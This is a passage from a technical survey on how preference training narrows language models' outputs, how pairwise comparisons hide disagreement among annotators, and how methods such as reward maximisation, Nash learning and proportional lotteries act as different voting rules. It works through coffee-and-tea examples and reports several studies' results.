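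The objective used in post-training seems to matter most. Jang and colleagues measured how well successive versions of OLMo 2 sampled from five simple distributions, such as a fair coin. The average distance from the target rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Extra pretraining on code did not cause a similar increase in a Qwen model, so more training is not harmful in itself. When they added only a fraction of the weight changes from fine-tuning to the base models, the error grew with the fraction.

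Preference training is only part of the cause, because supervised fine-tuning already narrows the answers. A Mistral model had the same problem, though its developer describes no reinforcement learning. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a blog post from the AI company Conjecture, reported that on some prompts asking for random numbers, an older OpenAI model fine-tuned on highly rated answers was more repetitive than one trained by reinforcement learning. Commenters disagreed because the poems from the model trained by reinforcement learning all sounded alike to them, which measuring one token at a time would miss.

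The choice of training examples also affects when models lose variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 through post-training. Variety fell most during fine-tuning when the fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, and during DPO when the sources were more varied.

Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers. The models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on survey answers became more varied. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments, predicted people's behaviour on unseen tasks better than it did before fine-tuning (an effect of 0.28). A single character and lower entropy may both describe a model that has learned to give one good answer to each prompt. This is appropriate for some prompts, and Karouzos and colleagues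 found that on some tasks nearly all of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers.

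## Whether one distribution mixes several preference orderings

A model can recommend coffee and tea equally often either because the people whose preferences it was trained on had no preference between them, or because some firmly preferred coffee and others firmly preferred tea. Either recommendation is fine in the first case, but in the second the recommendation should depend on which drink the user prefers.

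### What one comparison per person leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe the answers to a question with three numbers:

- μ is coffee's share of the choices minus tea's share.
- τ measures lasting disagreement. Each person leans toward one drink to a degree between −1 (always tea) and 1 (always coffee), and τ is the variance of these leanings across people.
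- α is the share of answers in which people would abstain or declare a tie if the form allowed it. Forced to choose, they toss a fair coin.

| Population | μ | τ | α | Coffee's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Anonymous comparisons determine μ, but Saravanan and colleagues prove that they are consistent with any α up to 1 − |μ| and any τ up to 1 − α − μ². For coffee against tea in the drinks example, μ is 0.02, so people with no preference could make up anywhere from 0 to 98% of the population. The comparisons determine all three numbers only when the vote is unanimous, as it is for tea against water, where μ is 1 and both α and τ must be 0.

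Single comparisons also don't show which answer satisfies people more in total. Suppose the 51% who choose coffee like it 1 point more than tea on some common scale, and the 49% who choose tea like it 1 point more than coffee. Coffee's average is then 0.02 higher. If the tea drinkers instead preferred tea by 5 points, tea's average would be 1.94 higher, but every comparison would have the same result. Randomness in people's choices doesn't solve this. Under the logistic rule, someone who prefers a drink by 5 points picks it 99.3% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 10 points picks it 99.995% of the time, so doubling the strength of the preference hardly changes the votes.

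Halpern and colleagues explain that identical win rates can come with different total rewards unless the chance of choosing an answer is a linear function of the difference in reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that, because anonymous comparisons do not determine the average reward, neither DPO nor ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can be relied on to find the model that maximises it.

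### When one comparison is enough for the total

This impossibility depends on how freely people's tastes can vary. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe every answer by a list of numerical features and every person by a list of weights whose squares add up to 1. A person's utility for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Someone who cares a lot about one feature must then care less about the others. Under this assumption, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest total utility:

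1. Write each comparison as the difference q between the two answers' features, scale it to length 1, and choose its direction at random.
2. For one person, average q over all directions, counting it as zero whenever the person picks the second answer. By symmetry, the result is a constant times the person's weights. The constant depends only on the number of features (for two features it is 1/π).
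3. Averaging over people as well gives the same constant times the average weights. This step uses only the share of people who pick the first answer for each q, so each person needs to answer just one question.
4. The average weights give the average utility of any answer.

The researcher must be able to find prompts and answers that differ in any direction of the feature space, which is demanding. The limit on the weights is also partly a moral assumption, because it rules out one person having more at stake than another.

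Even under these assumptions, single comparisons cannot show how a population is divided. Suppose the features are formality and length. One population is split evenly between people who want formal answers and people who want informal ones, and another between people who want long answers and people who want short ones. In both populations, every comparison splits 50–50 and the average weight on each feature is zero, but a very formal answer would divide the first population and make no difference to the second.

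A developer who cares about fairness needs to know this spread. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first response higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

### Asking for a little more

Two comparisons per person would distinguish the two populations. In the first, someone who picks a formal answer on one topic will tend to pick one on another, whereas in the second the two choices would be unrelated. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, although estimating all of it takes more people than estimating the spread alone. One question per person is also enough if the question is whether the preference exceeds a certain strength, for almost any choice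 of that strength. The strength ratings that developers commonly reduce to a win or a loss could therefore provide much of the missing information.

Asking people the same question twice gives a way to measure τ without any assumption about features. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ is twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts an earlier answer. If two random people disagree 50% of the time and individuals change their answers 20% of the time, τ is 0.6. People who are torn and people who have no preference both change their answers half the time, so repeated questions can't separate them, but an option to abstain can. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both repeated answers and abstentions to tell reliably whether to average disagreement away as noise, personalise the answer, or ask for more information.

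The method assumes that people's second answers depend only on their tastes. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem to have firmer preferences than they do. The method also needs a fair amount of data. With 64 people answering twice, the standard error of τ can be as large as 0.125.

Another option is to ask people for the best of three answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models people's utilities as jointly normal and proves that, under its assumptions, best-of-three choices can determine the correlations between utilities, which pairwise choices can never do. Suppose coffee, black tea and green tea have the same average utility and the same variance. Every pair splits 50–50, whether or not people who like one tea also like the other. If the three utilities are uncorrelated, each drink is the favourite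 of a third of the people. If the two teas have a correlation of 0.9 and coffee is uncorrelated with them, coffee is the favourite of 45% and each tea of about 27.5%, because the teas compete for the same people.

This method addresses a different question from the one about indifference. Multiplying everyone's utilities by ten would not change any of their choices, so the method cannot distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. A normal distribution also has a single peak, so it poorly fits two groups with opposing preferences.

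Response times can be recorded without asking extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, and a stronger preference makes the evidence drift faster. With boundaries at −1 and 1 and a standard amount of noise, an indifferent person takes 1 unit of time on average, and a person with a strong preference, whose evidence drifts at a rate of 5, takes 0.2. When answers split evenly, slow responses would therefore suggest indifference, while quick ones would suggest two camps with strong, opposing preferences.

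Under this model, a researcher can recover the population's average preference from anonymous annotators' choices and response times, even if the boundary has to be estimated from the same data. This requires all annotators to share the same boundary, but cautious people probably have a wider one. Long answers also take more time to read, regardless of the reader's preference. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, although they easily could.

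### One scale for a model's own choices

Researchers also ask language models to choose between pairs of items, and usually fit a single scale to the results. Each item has a score, each choice adds independent random noise to both scores, and the item with the higher sum wins. The Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model, which uses normally distributed noise, are two versions. Chawla and colleagues cite Mazeika and others, who fitted a Thurstonian model to language models' choices in 2025 and, by Chawla and colleagues' account, found that preference alignment improves with model size. On the single-scale view, a language model that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A does so only because of noise.

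Repeating a question tells us less about a model than about a person, because each sample starts afresh. A thousand samples are like single answers from a thousand different people. If a model used one ordering half the time and its reverse the other half, it would choose each item in every pair 50% of the time, as an indifferent model would. Evidence for several orderings therefore has to come from patterns across different pairs.

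Chawla and colleagues looked for such patterns in the forced choices of their seven open models. Two of their four sets of 50 items have correct answers. In one, the models choose which of two US cities has more people, and in the other, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the remaining two sets, they choose which joke is funnier and, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, which of two people a runaway car should hit.

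Any single scale with independent, identical noise obeys a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The drinks example breaks the rule. Coffee beats tea 51% of the time and tea always beats water, so coffee should always beat water, but it does so only 51% of the time. The test for a model has three steps:

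1. Rank the items by Borda score. For every three items, measure how far the first item's win rate against the third falls short of the higher of the other two rates, and average these shortfalls.
2. Fit a curve that predicts each win rate from the gap between the two Borda scores and never falls as the gap grows. This approximates the best single-scale account of the data.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve to see how large the shortfall gets by chance.

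The real shortfall exceeded chance in nearly every case, including within each fixed wording and order of presentation. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the excess was often small, with a median across conditions between 0.01 and 0.04 in most cases. The medians ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. A single scale may therefore be a decent summary of a model's preferences even if it is wrong.

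The test can also miss a mixture. The drinks example would score zero because Borda ranks tea above coffee, and tea's 100% win rate against water leaves no shortfall.

### Fitting several orderings

Rejecting a single scale does not establish that there are several. The noise could be correlated, as in the example with the two teas, or the model could compare different pairs on different features. Correlated normal noise can violate strong transitivity, though it cannot produce a full cycle like GPT-OSS's. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge these alternatives but pursue the idea that a model mixes several consistent orderings. In their mixture Bradley–Terry model,

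P(A over B) = Σ π_k × [t_k/2 + (1 − t_k) × σ(s_k(A) − s_k(B))]

Each choice uses ordering k with probability π_k. Given that ordering, the choice is a coin toss with probability t_k and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule with the ordering's scores s_k. The coin toss covers cases where a language model writes that it is picking at random. The fit allows up to five orderings and favours using few.

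The effective number of orderings is the exponential of the entropy of the weights π_k, so three equal weights give 3. People's choices in the moral dilemmas had weights of about 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.57. An asterisk marks fits that failed a convergence check.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
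| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |

A mixture has more parameters than a single scale, so it will always fit the data at least as well. To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues repeatedly hid all choices for a fifth of the pairs and predicted those choices from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single scale did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence that the choices contain structure a single scale misses. They did not try a model with correlated noise, which might have predicted the hidden choices just as well.

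The highest numbers in the table are the least reliable. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 and OLMo's 4.86 are close to the limit of five, so the true number of orderings could be higher, or the fit could be spreading weight across orderings because no small set works. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five, especially for the rarer ones. It also did worse when many orderings were similar or most choices were random.

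Mixing can't explain all of the inconsistency, because the fit found only one ordering in some cases where the choices were inconsistent. Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas failed the transitivity test, and OLMo's choices about half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls (0.077). If mixing had caused these violations, the fit should have found at least two orderings in each case.

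### Value systems, errors or annotators

The orderings are easiest to interpret as values in the moral dilemmas. The most common human ordering protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second most common protects doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, which resembles the first with a rank correlation of 0.68. Chawla and colleagues count this as a success for alignment, but the model also leaves out the orderings behind 41% of people's choices. They did not test the model's base version, so it is unclear whether preference training narrowed the model to one ordering.

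The factual tasks show that a model's answers can mix several orderings without reflecting several value systems. Four of the seven models needed more than two effective orderings for city populations. Denver, the 19th largest US city, ranked third in two of DeepSeek-R1's orderings, which had a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. The same fitting method produced the moral orderings. Nothing outside the choices themselves confirms what those orderings represent, so some of them could also be quirks about particular items.

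The orderings also do not have to correspond to groups of annotators. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb conflicting views from the many people who wrote their pretraining text and from annotators during post-training. The pretraining explanation is more plausible, because a standard reward model averages over annotators before the language model learns from it, so the reward does not distinguish between groups. Reasoning models could also produce several orderings because different reasoning texts lead to different choices. A direct test would train one model on comparisons from two groups with known, opposed orderings and another on comparisons from only one of those groups, then fit the mixture to both models.

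Wherever these orderings come from, they can make comparisons of models' overall rankings misleading. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS rank the people in the moral dilemmas differently overall, but some of their individual orderings agree. Other pairs of models have similar average rankings but contain orderings that conflict. A user who asks a question once gets one sampled answer, which may follow any of the model's orderings.

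### Training a model to describe the beliefs

In November 2026, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, proposed training a model to state which beliefs lie behind a pooled probability. Their example is Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. Half the viewers might see a peaceful night and feel content while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad, or every viewer might be torn between the two feelings. Ordinary training scores the model's prediction against one person's choice at a time, so it teaches the model 50–50 in both cases. Their method, belief-grouped policy optimization (BGPO), works as follows:

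1. The model reads a question and writes a list of up to four beliefs. For each, it estimates the share of people who hold it and how those people divide among labelled groups, such as political parties.
2. It predicts how the holders of each belief would answer.
3. Bayes' rule estimates which belief produced each real person's answer. If two equally common beliefs give "sad" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, a sad answer counts 89% toward the first and 11% toward the second, leaving labels aside.
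4. Training rewards each belief's prediction for fitting the answers credited to it. It rewards the whole list for fitting the answers and labels together, minus a small charge for each belief.
5. To find rare beliefs, the model also writes lists after seeing four real answers. These lists gain probability only if they predict four other answers better than competing lists do.

After training, the model takes only the question as input, and its pooled prediction is the average of the beliefs' predictions weighted by their shares. Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on five datasets and compared the predictions for each labelled group with that group's real answers. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the larger model, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical.

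| Dataset | Best other method | BGPO |
|---|---|---|
| US opinion surveys | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| International opinion surveys | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| Emotions about paintings | 0.316 | 0.302 |
| Beauty of photographs | 0.220 | 0.203 |

The improvement is large for US opinion and small for images. BGPO generated up to three times as much text per question during training as the other reinforcement learning methods, so the extra computation may explain some of the improvement.

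Better predictions do not prove that the beliefs are real. For one landscape painting, the model gave a 37% share to a belief that favours sadness, although no annotator chose it. It also predicted that 41% of Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, but 80% did. To test the beliefs directly, Li and colleagues created artificial raters who pick an object in a picture by one of four rules, such as always taking the red one. Group labels matched the raters' rules only 70% of the time, but BGPO sorted the answers by rule almost perfectly. Assigning credit by label instead of by Bayes' rule more than doubled the error.

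Each of these raters would always give the same answer, so the test does not show whether the method can recognise people whose answers vary. In general, it cannot if each person answers only once. Suppose viewers of the painting come from two equally large groups, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second say they feel content. One list could give each group its own belief, so that every member of the first group has a 70% chance of answering "content" and every member of the second has a 30% chance. Another list could contain one belief whose holders always answer "content" and one whose holders always answer "sad", with 70% of the first group and 30% of the second holding the "content" belief. Both lists have two beliefs and predict the same answers from each group, so they earn the same reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one answer per person leaves such ties, which the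 model's prior leanings then break. Asking some viewers a second time would provide evidence to break them, since people would change their answers 42% of the time if the first list were right and never if the second were.

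## Which voting rule the trained distribution carries out

A preference-trained model turns a population's comparisons into a probability for every answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that voting theorists already study rules of this kind, called probabilistic social choice functions, which turn people's rankings into a lottery over the options. Different training methods carry out different rules, and the drinks example shows how much these rules can differ.

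### Three rules for one population

A model trained to maximise reward without a penalty always answers "tea", the drink with the highest Borda score, and a model trained the ordinary way at β = 0.1 nearly always does. A model that followed a maximal lottery, which is based on majority votes between pairs, would always answer "coffee". Under first-choice proportionality, the probability of each drink equals the share of people who like it best. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking one person at random and serving everyone that person's favourite.

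| | Coffee | Tea | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 0% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 51% | 49% |
| First-choice proportionality | 51% | 49% | 50% | 25% |

Under reward maximisation, a majority's first choice can lose to an answer that nobody ranks last. The method is also easy to manipulate. If the coffee drinkers claimed to prefer water to tea, the Borda scores would be 0.51 for coffee, 0.50 for water and 0.49 for tea, and the model would always answer "coffee".

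The maximal lottery follows the majority, and water doesn't affect its choice between coffee and tea, but 49% of people always get the drink they like least. Proportionality gives each drink a probability equal to its share of first choices, so a small change in the votes changes the probabilities only slightly. But it doesn't take into account people's lower choices, which are what make tea a compromise.

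### Maximal lotteries

An answer's margin over another is its share of the votes between the two minus the other's share. Coffee has a margin of 0.02 over tea and the same over water, and tea has a margin of 1 over water. Two lotteries can be compared by repeatedly drawing an answer from each and averaging the first answer's margin over the second. A lottery is maximal if its average margin over every other lottery is at least zero.

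An answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives it all of the probability. Coffee is the Condorcet winner here. But majorities can form a cycle. Suppose 45% of people rank coffee over tea over water, 35% rank tea over water over coffee, and 20% rank water over coffee over tea. Coffee beats tea by 65 to 35, tea beats water by 80 to 20, and water beats coffee by 55 to 45. Every drink loses to another, so the maximal lottery has to randomise.

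In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here coffee beats tea by 0.30, tea beats water by 0.60, and water beats coffee by 0.10, so coffee gets 60%, tea 10% and water 30%. Against someone who always answers "tea", the lottery gains 0.60 × 0.30 from coffee and loses 0.30 × 0.60 from water, for a net of zero. The gains and losses also cancel against someone who always answers "coffee" or always answers "water". If the three groups were equally large, each drink would get a third.

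The maximal lottery can mix answers without representing people proportionally. Tea is the favourite of 35% of people and has the highest Borda score (0.575), so reward maximisation would always choose it, but the maximal lottery gives it only 10%. An answer can also lose probability by gaining support. Tea would get 12.5% if some of the people who like coffee best (10% of all people, out of the 45% who prefer coffee) ranked water above tea. When they rank tea above water instead, its probability falls to 10%.

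Kenneth Arrow proved that no ordinary voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable requirements all at once. Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend maximal lotteries by citing Brandl and Brandt's 2020 proof that only this rule satisfies probabilistic versions of those requirements. Exact copies of an answer also do no harm, since they only split its probability. But according to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies can still change the probabilities of the other answers, no matter how close the copies are to the original.

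### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, trains a language model toward a maximal lottery. Developers first fit a network that predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Unlike a reward model, this network can represent cyclic preferences. Developers then train the language model to maximize its win rate in a game against the strongest possible opponent. Both players can choose from the same answers, so neither can guarantee a win rate above 50%. A strategy that guarantees 50% is a Nash equilibrium strategy, which is the same thing as a maximal lottery.

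When there are only a few possible answers, a linear program finds the solution directly. A language model has too many possible answers for that, so developers use self-play. The model generates answers, the preference network compares them with answers from the model's current or earlier versions, and training makes the winning answers more likely.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that people with no preference don't affect the target as long as they choose at random. Coffee would therefore get all the probability even if 98% of people were indifferent between coffee and tea and the other 2% preferred coffee.

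In practice, Nash learning also uses a penalty for leaving the reference model, which Halpern and colleagues describe as applying to both players. By the same argument as for ordinary training, the equilibrium is proportional to

reference(y) × exp(win rate of y against the trained model / β)

The win rate replaces the reward and changes as the model changes. In the drinks example, the solution at β = 0.1 gives coffee a probability of 0.65, tea 0.33 and water 0.02. Coffee and tea keep almost the same two-to-one odds they started with, because their win rates differ by only about 0.01 after a 51 to 49 vote. At β = 0.01, coffee gets 0.84. So a model trained this way follows the majority on close questions only if the penalty is very weak.

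Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model, to name a favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons from simulated people. One copy learned from a reward model and another from self-play.

| Simulated population | Reward training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
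| The same people, without green | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Equal thirds in a majority cycle | One colour always (green in the run shown) | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory closely. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so the reward-trained model's choice depended on chance in the data or training. But the task had only one prompt and three one-word answers, so it didn't test the hard part of real training, where the preference network has to predict preferences between texts that nobody has compared.

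### When the Nash solution mixes

Nash learning does not always keep minority views in a model's answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without a penalty or exact ties, the solution gives probability to more than one answer if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. A mixed solution always includes at least three answers, so when there are only two, an answer preferred by 51% of people gets all the probability.

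They then ask how often a Condorcet winner exists when a few labelers rank many answers at random. In their model, each labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining answers, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. For m labelers and n answers, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. The rate is 1/√n with three labelers and close to 1/n with many. With enough answers, the Nash solution therefore almost always gives probability to more than one answer.

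The theorem gives only limited support for diversity because it fixes the number of labelers while the number of answers grows. If the weights differed and everyone in the population voted, the answer with the highest weight would beat every other answer, and the Nash solution would always choose it. So the mixing in this model comes from asking too few people, not from lasting disagreement. Real answers also include many paraphrases, which people do not rank independently. For three answers, Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle.

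Even when there is a cycle, some popular answers can get no probability. In one of their examples, four answers form a cycle, and three of them get a third of the probability each. The fourth gets none, although two thirds of people prefer it to one of the other three.

### Giving groups their share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for first-choice proportionality instead. No method can achieve it exactly from pairwise comparisons, because populations with different favourites can produce the same votes. If half of people rank coffee over tea over water and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits 50–50, and the favourites are coffee and water. If half rank tea over coffee over water and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair again splits 50–50, but the favourites are tea and water.

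The comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is coffee picks it in every comparison, so this group can't be larger than coffee's lowest win rate, written u. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to its u. In the original drinks example, u is 0.51 for coffee, 0.49 for tea and 0 for water, so the method gives exactly the first-choice shares. It also does so in the uneven cycle, where the values are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. When every pair splits 50–50, each drink has a u of 0.5 and gets a third of the probability. If half the population shares a favourite, that drink then gets a third of the probability instead of half, which is two thirds of its fair share.

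In general, each group gets at least 1 divided by the sum of all the u values, as a fraction of its fair share. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone. Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity means that an answer never loses probability when people rank it higher.
- Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favours it too.
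- Population-proportional alignment means that every answer gets at least some positive fraction of the share of people who like it best.
- Population-bounded manipulability means that a group's size limits how much probability it can win for its favourite by misreporting its other preferences.

Neither reward maximisation nor maximal lotteries satisfies the last two. The limit on manipulation is loose in the worst case, since a group with 20% of the population might still push its favourite to 60%. But the coffee drinkers' lie from earlier would backfire, because claiming to prefer water to tea raises water's u from 0 to 0.49, which lowers coffee's probability from 51% to 34%.

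Proportionality conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner, so Kim and colleagues add a setting, b, that trades one for the other. Each u is multiplied by exp(b × u), so a larger b shifts more probability to the answer with the highest u. When the vote is 51 to 49, even b = 100 gives coffee a probability of only 88%.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With M answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, so the guarantee is useful only after someone has sorted them into a few kinds.

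Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Reward maximisation recommended films that people preferred to a random film 78% of the time, and Nash learning did almost as well, but both left some groups with nothing. The proportional method's recommendations were preferred only 60% of the time, but every film got at least 49% of its fair share. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward maximisation, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with b = 1.

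The results for language models are less convincing. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated preferences among ten colours. The worst-served colour got 9% of its fair share, compared with almost none under DPO, but the win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% under DPO. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 in place of the annotators, the worst-served group's fraction rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when groups differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise. GPT-4.1 also classified the answers, which added noise.

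### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

Pairwise votes don't show how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost as a result. The paper gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assumes that people choose A over B with probability σ(s × (utility of A − utility of B)), where σ is the logistic function. The higher the sharpness s, the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case, so the best possible distortion is 1.

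Some loss is unavoidable. Let s be 5, and suppose that 20% of people value coffee at 1 and every other drink at 0, while the rest value coffee at 0 and every other drink at 0.1. When coffee is compared with another drink, the first group picks coffee 99% of the time and the second group picks the other drink 62% of the time. Every pair of drinks then splits almost exactly 50–50, although coffee's average utility is 0.20 and every other drink's is 0.08. With only one comparison per person, no rule can identify coffee as the drink with the highest average utility.

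Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning does as well as any method can in the worst case:

1. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, with slope 1/4, and flattens toward the ends. For utilities between 0 and 1, the chance of picking A over B minus one half is therefore at most s × (utility of A / 4 − ℓ × utility of B), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.
2. This bound is linear in the utilities, so it still holds after averaging over all people and over the answers two models give.
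3. The Nash solution wins at least half the time against any allowed model, including the one with the highest average utility. So 0 ≤ (Nash model's average utility)/4 − ℓ × (highest average utility).
4. Rearranging shows that the highest average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash model's.

The proof for reward maximisation without a penalty has to use the bound from step 1 twice, so the guarantee is the square of this number.

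| Sharpness s | Guaranteed limit for Nash learning | Guaranteed limit for reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The limits for Nash learning are exact, but those for reward maximisation may overstate its worst case, which for large s is between about s and s²/4.

The Nash guarantee still holds when the model must stay close to a reference, provided the model is compared only with models that stay at least as close. Under the same requirement, the worst case for reward training grows exponentially with s. Suppose 3% of people care only about water, the other 97% value coffee at 1, tea at 0.2 and water at 0, and s is again 5. Tea wins 3.2% of its comparisons with coffee, while water wins 3.6% because the people who care only about water nearly always choose it. If almost all the comparisons involve coffee, water gets a higher reward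 than tea.

This does no harm as long as the model can answer "coffee", which has the highest reward. But if the reference model almost never mentions coffee, training can do little except choose between tea and water. It chooses water, although tea's average utility is more than six times as high. In a similar example with s = 10, the ratio is about 500. Nash learning would choose tea, because most people prefer tea to water in a direct comparison.

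*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. For reward training with clipped rewards (rewards kept within fixed limits), the distortion grows in proportion to s × B, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model. If coffee made up 90% of the compared answers but only 0.1% of the reference model's, B would be at least 6.8. Without any mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant times s, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

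Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and their results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues had left open the case without a mismatch. Given the reply, the exponential case looks avoidable, because developers can collect comparisons of answers from the reference model itself, as many already do. The risk is greater for developers who reuse a public dataset of other models' answers. Both papers give worst-case bounds, so neither shows how large the loss of satisfaction is with real models.

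### Small changes in the population

Maximal lotteries can change abruptly when the population changes slightly. If coffee's support fell from 51% to 49%, tea would become the Condorcet winner and its probability would jump from 0 to 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling different groups causes the same problem. The paper studies lotteries over models, which can replace leaderboard rankings, but the same mathematics applies to lotteries over answers.

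In their example, English and Spanish speakers both prefer model 1 to model 2, and model 2 to model 3, by 80 to 20. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 by 80 to 20, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If 51% of the pooled votes come from English speakers, model 1 gets all the probability. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%. A change in who votes could have the same effect as a real change in opinion.

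Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the lowest expected margin over all groups and opponents. They grouped votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery also gave some probability to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, which raised the win rate in the worst-served language group.

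The robust lottery requires group labels and ignores the size of each group. If the groups are coffee drinkers and tea drinkers, it gives each drink 50%, even if coffee drinkers outnumber tea drinkers nine to one. This may suit language groups, where a developer wants the product to work for everyone. It seems harder to justify for opinions, since any small faction could get an equal share by being labeled a group.

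### One sampled answer per user

Under proportional probabilities, a tea drinker who asks for one recommendation gets coffee 51% of the time, even though the probabilities look fair across a population. Slightly fewer users get their first choice than if the model always answered "coffee", so this lottery doesn't make people more satisfied on average. It does change who loses, because someone in the minority on every question would sometimes get a preferred answer under the lottery but never under majority rule.

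A model that knows or can ask what a user likes has little reason to choose at random. Drawing lots is a sensible way to share something that only one person can have, but recommending tea to one user takes nothing away from another. A lottery is easier to justify when variety is useful in itself. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of models over repeated use keeps answers diverse, which can help in creative work. Greedy decoding would remove that benefit and turn the proportional rule into a plurality vote, since the model would always answer "coffee".

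### Showing several answers

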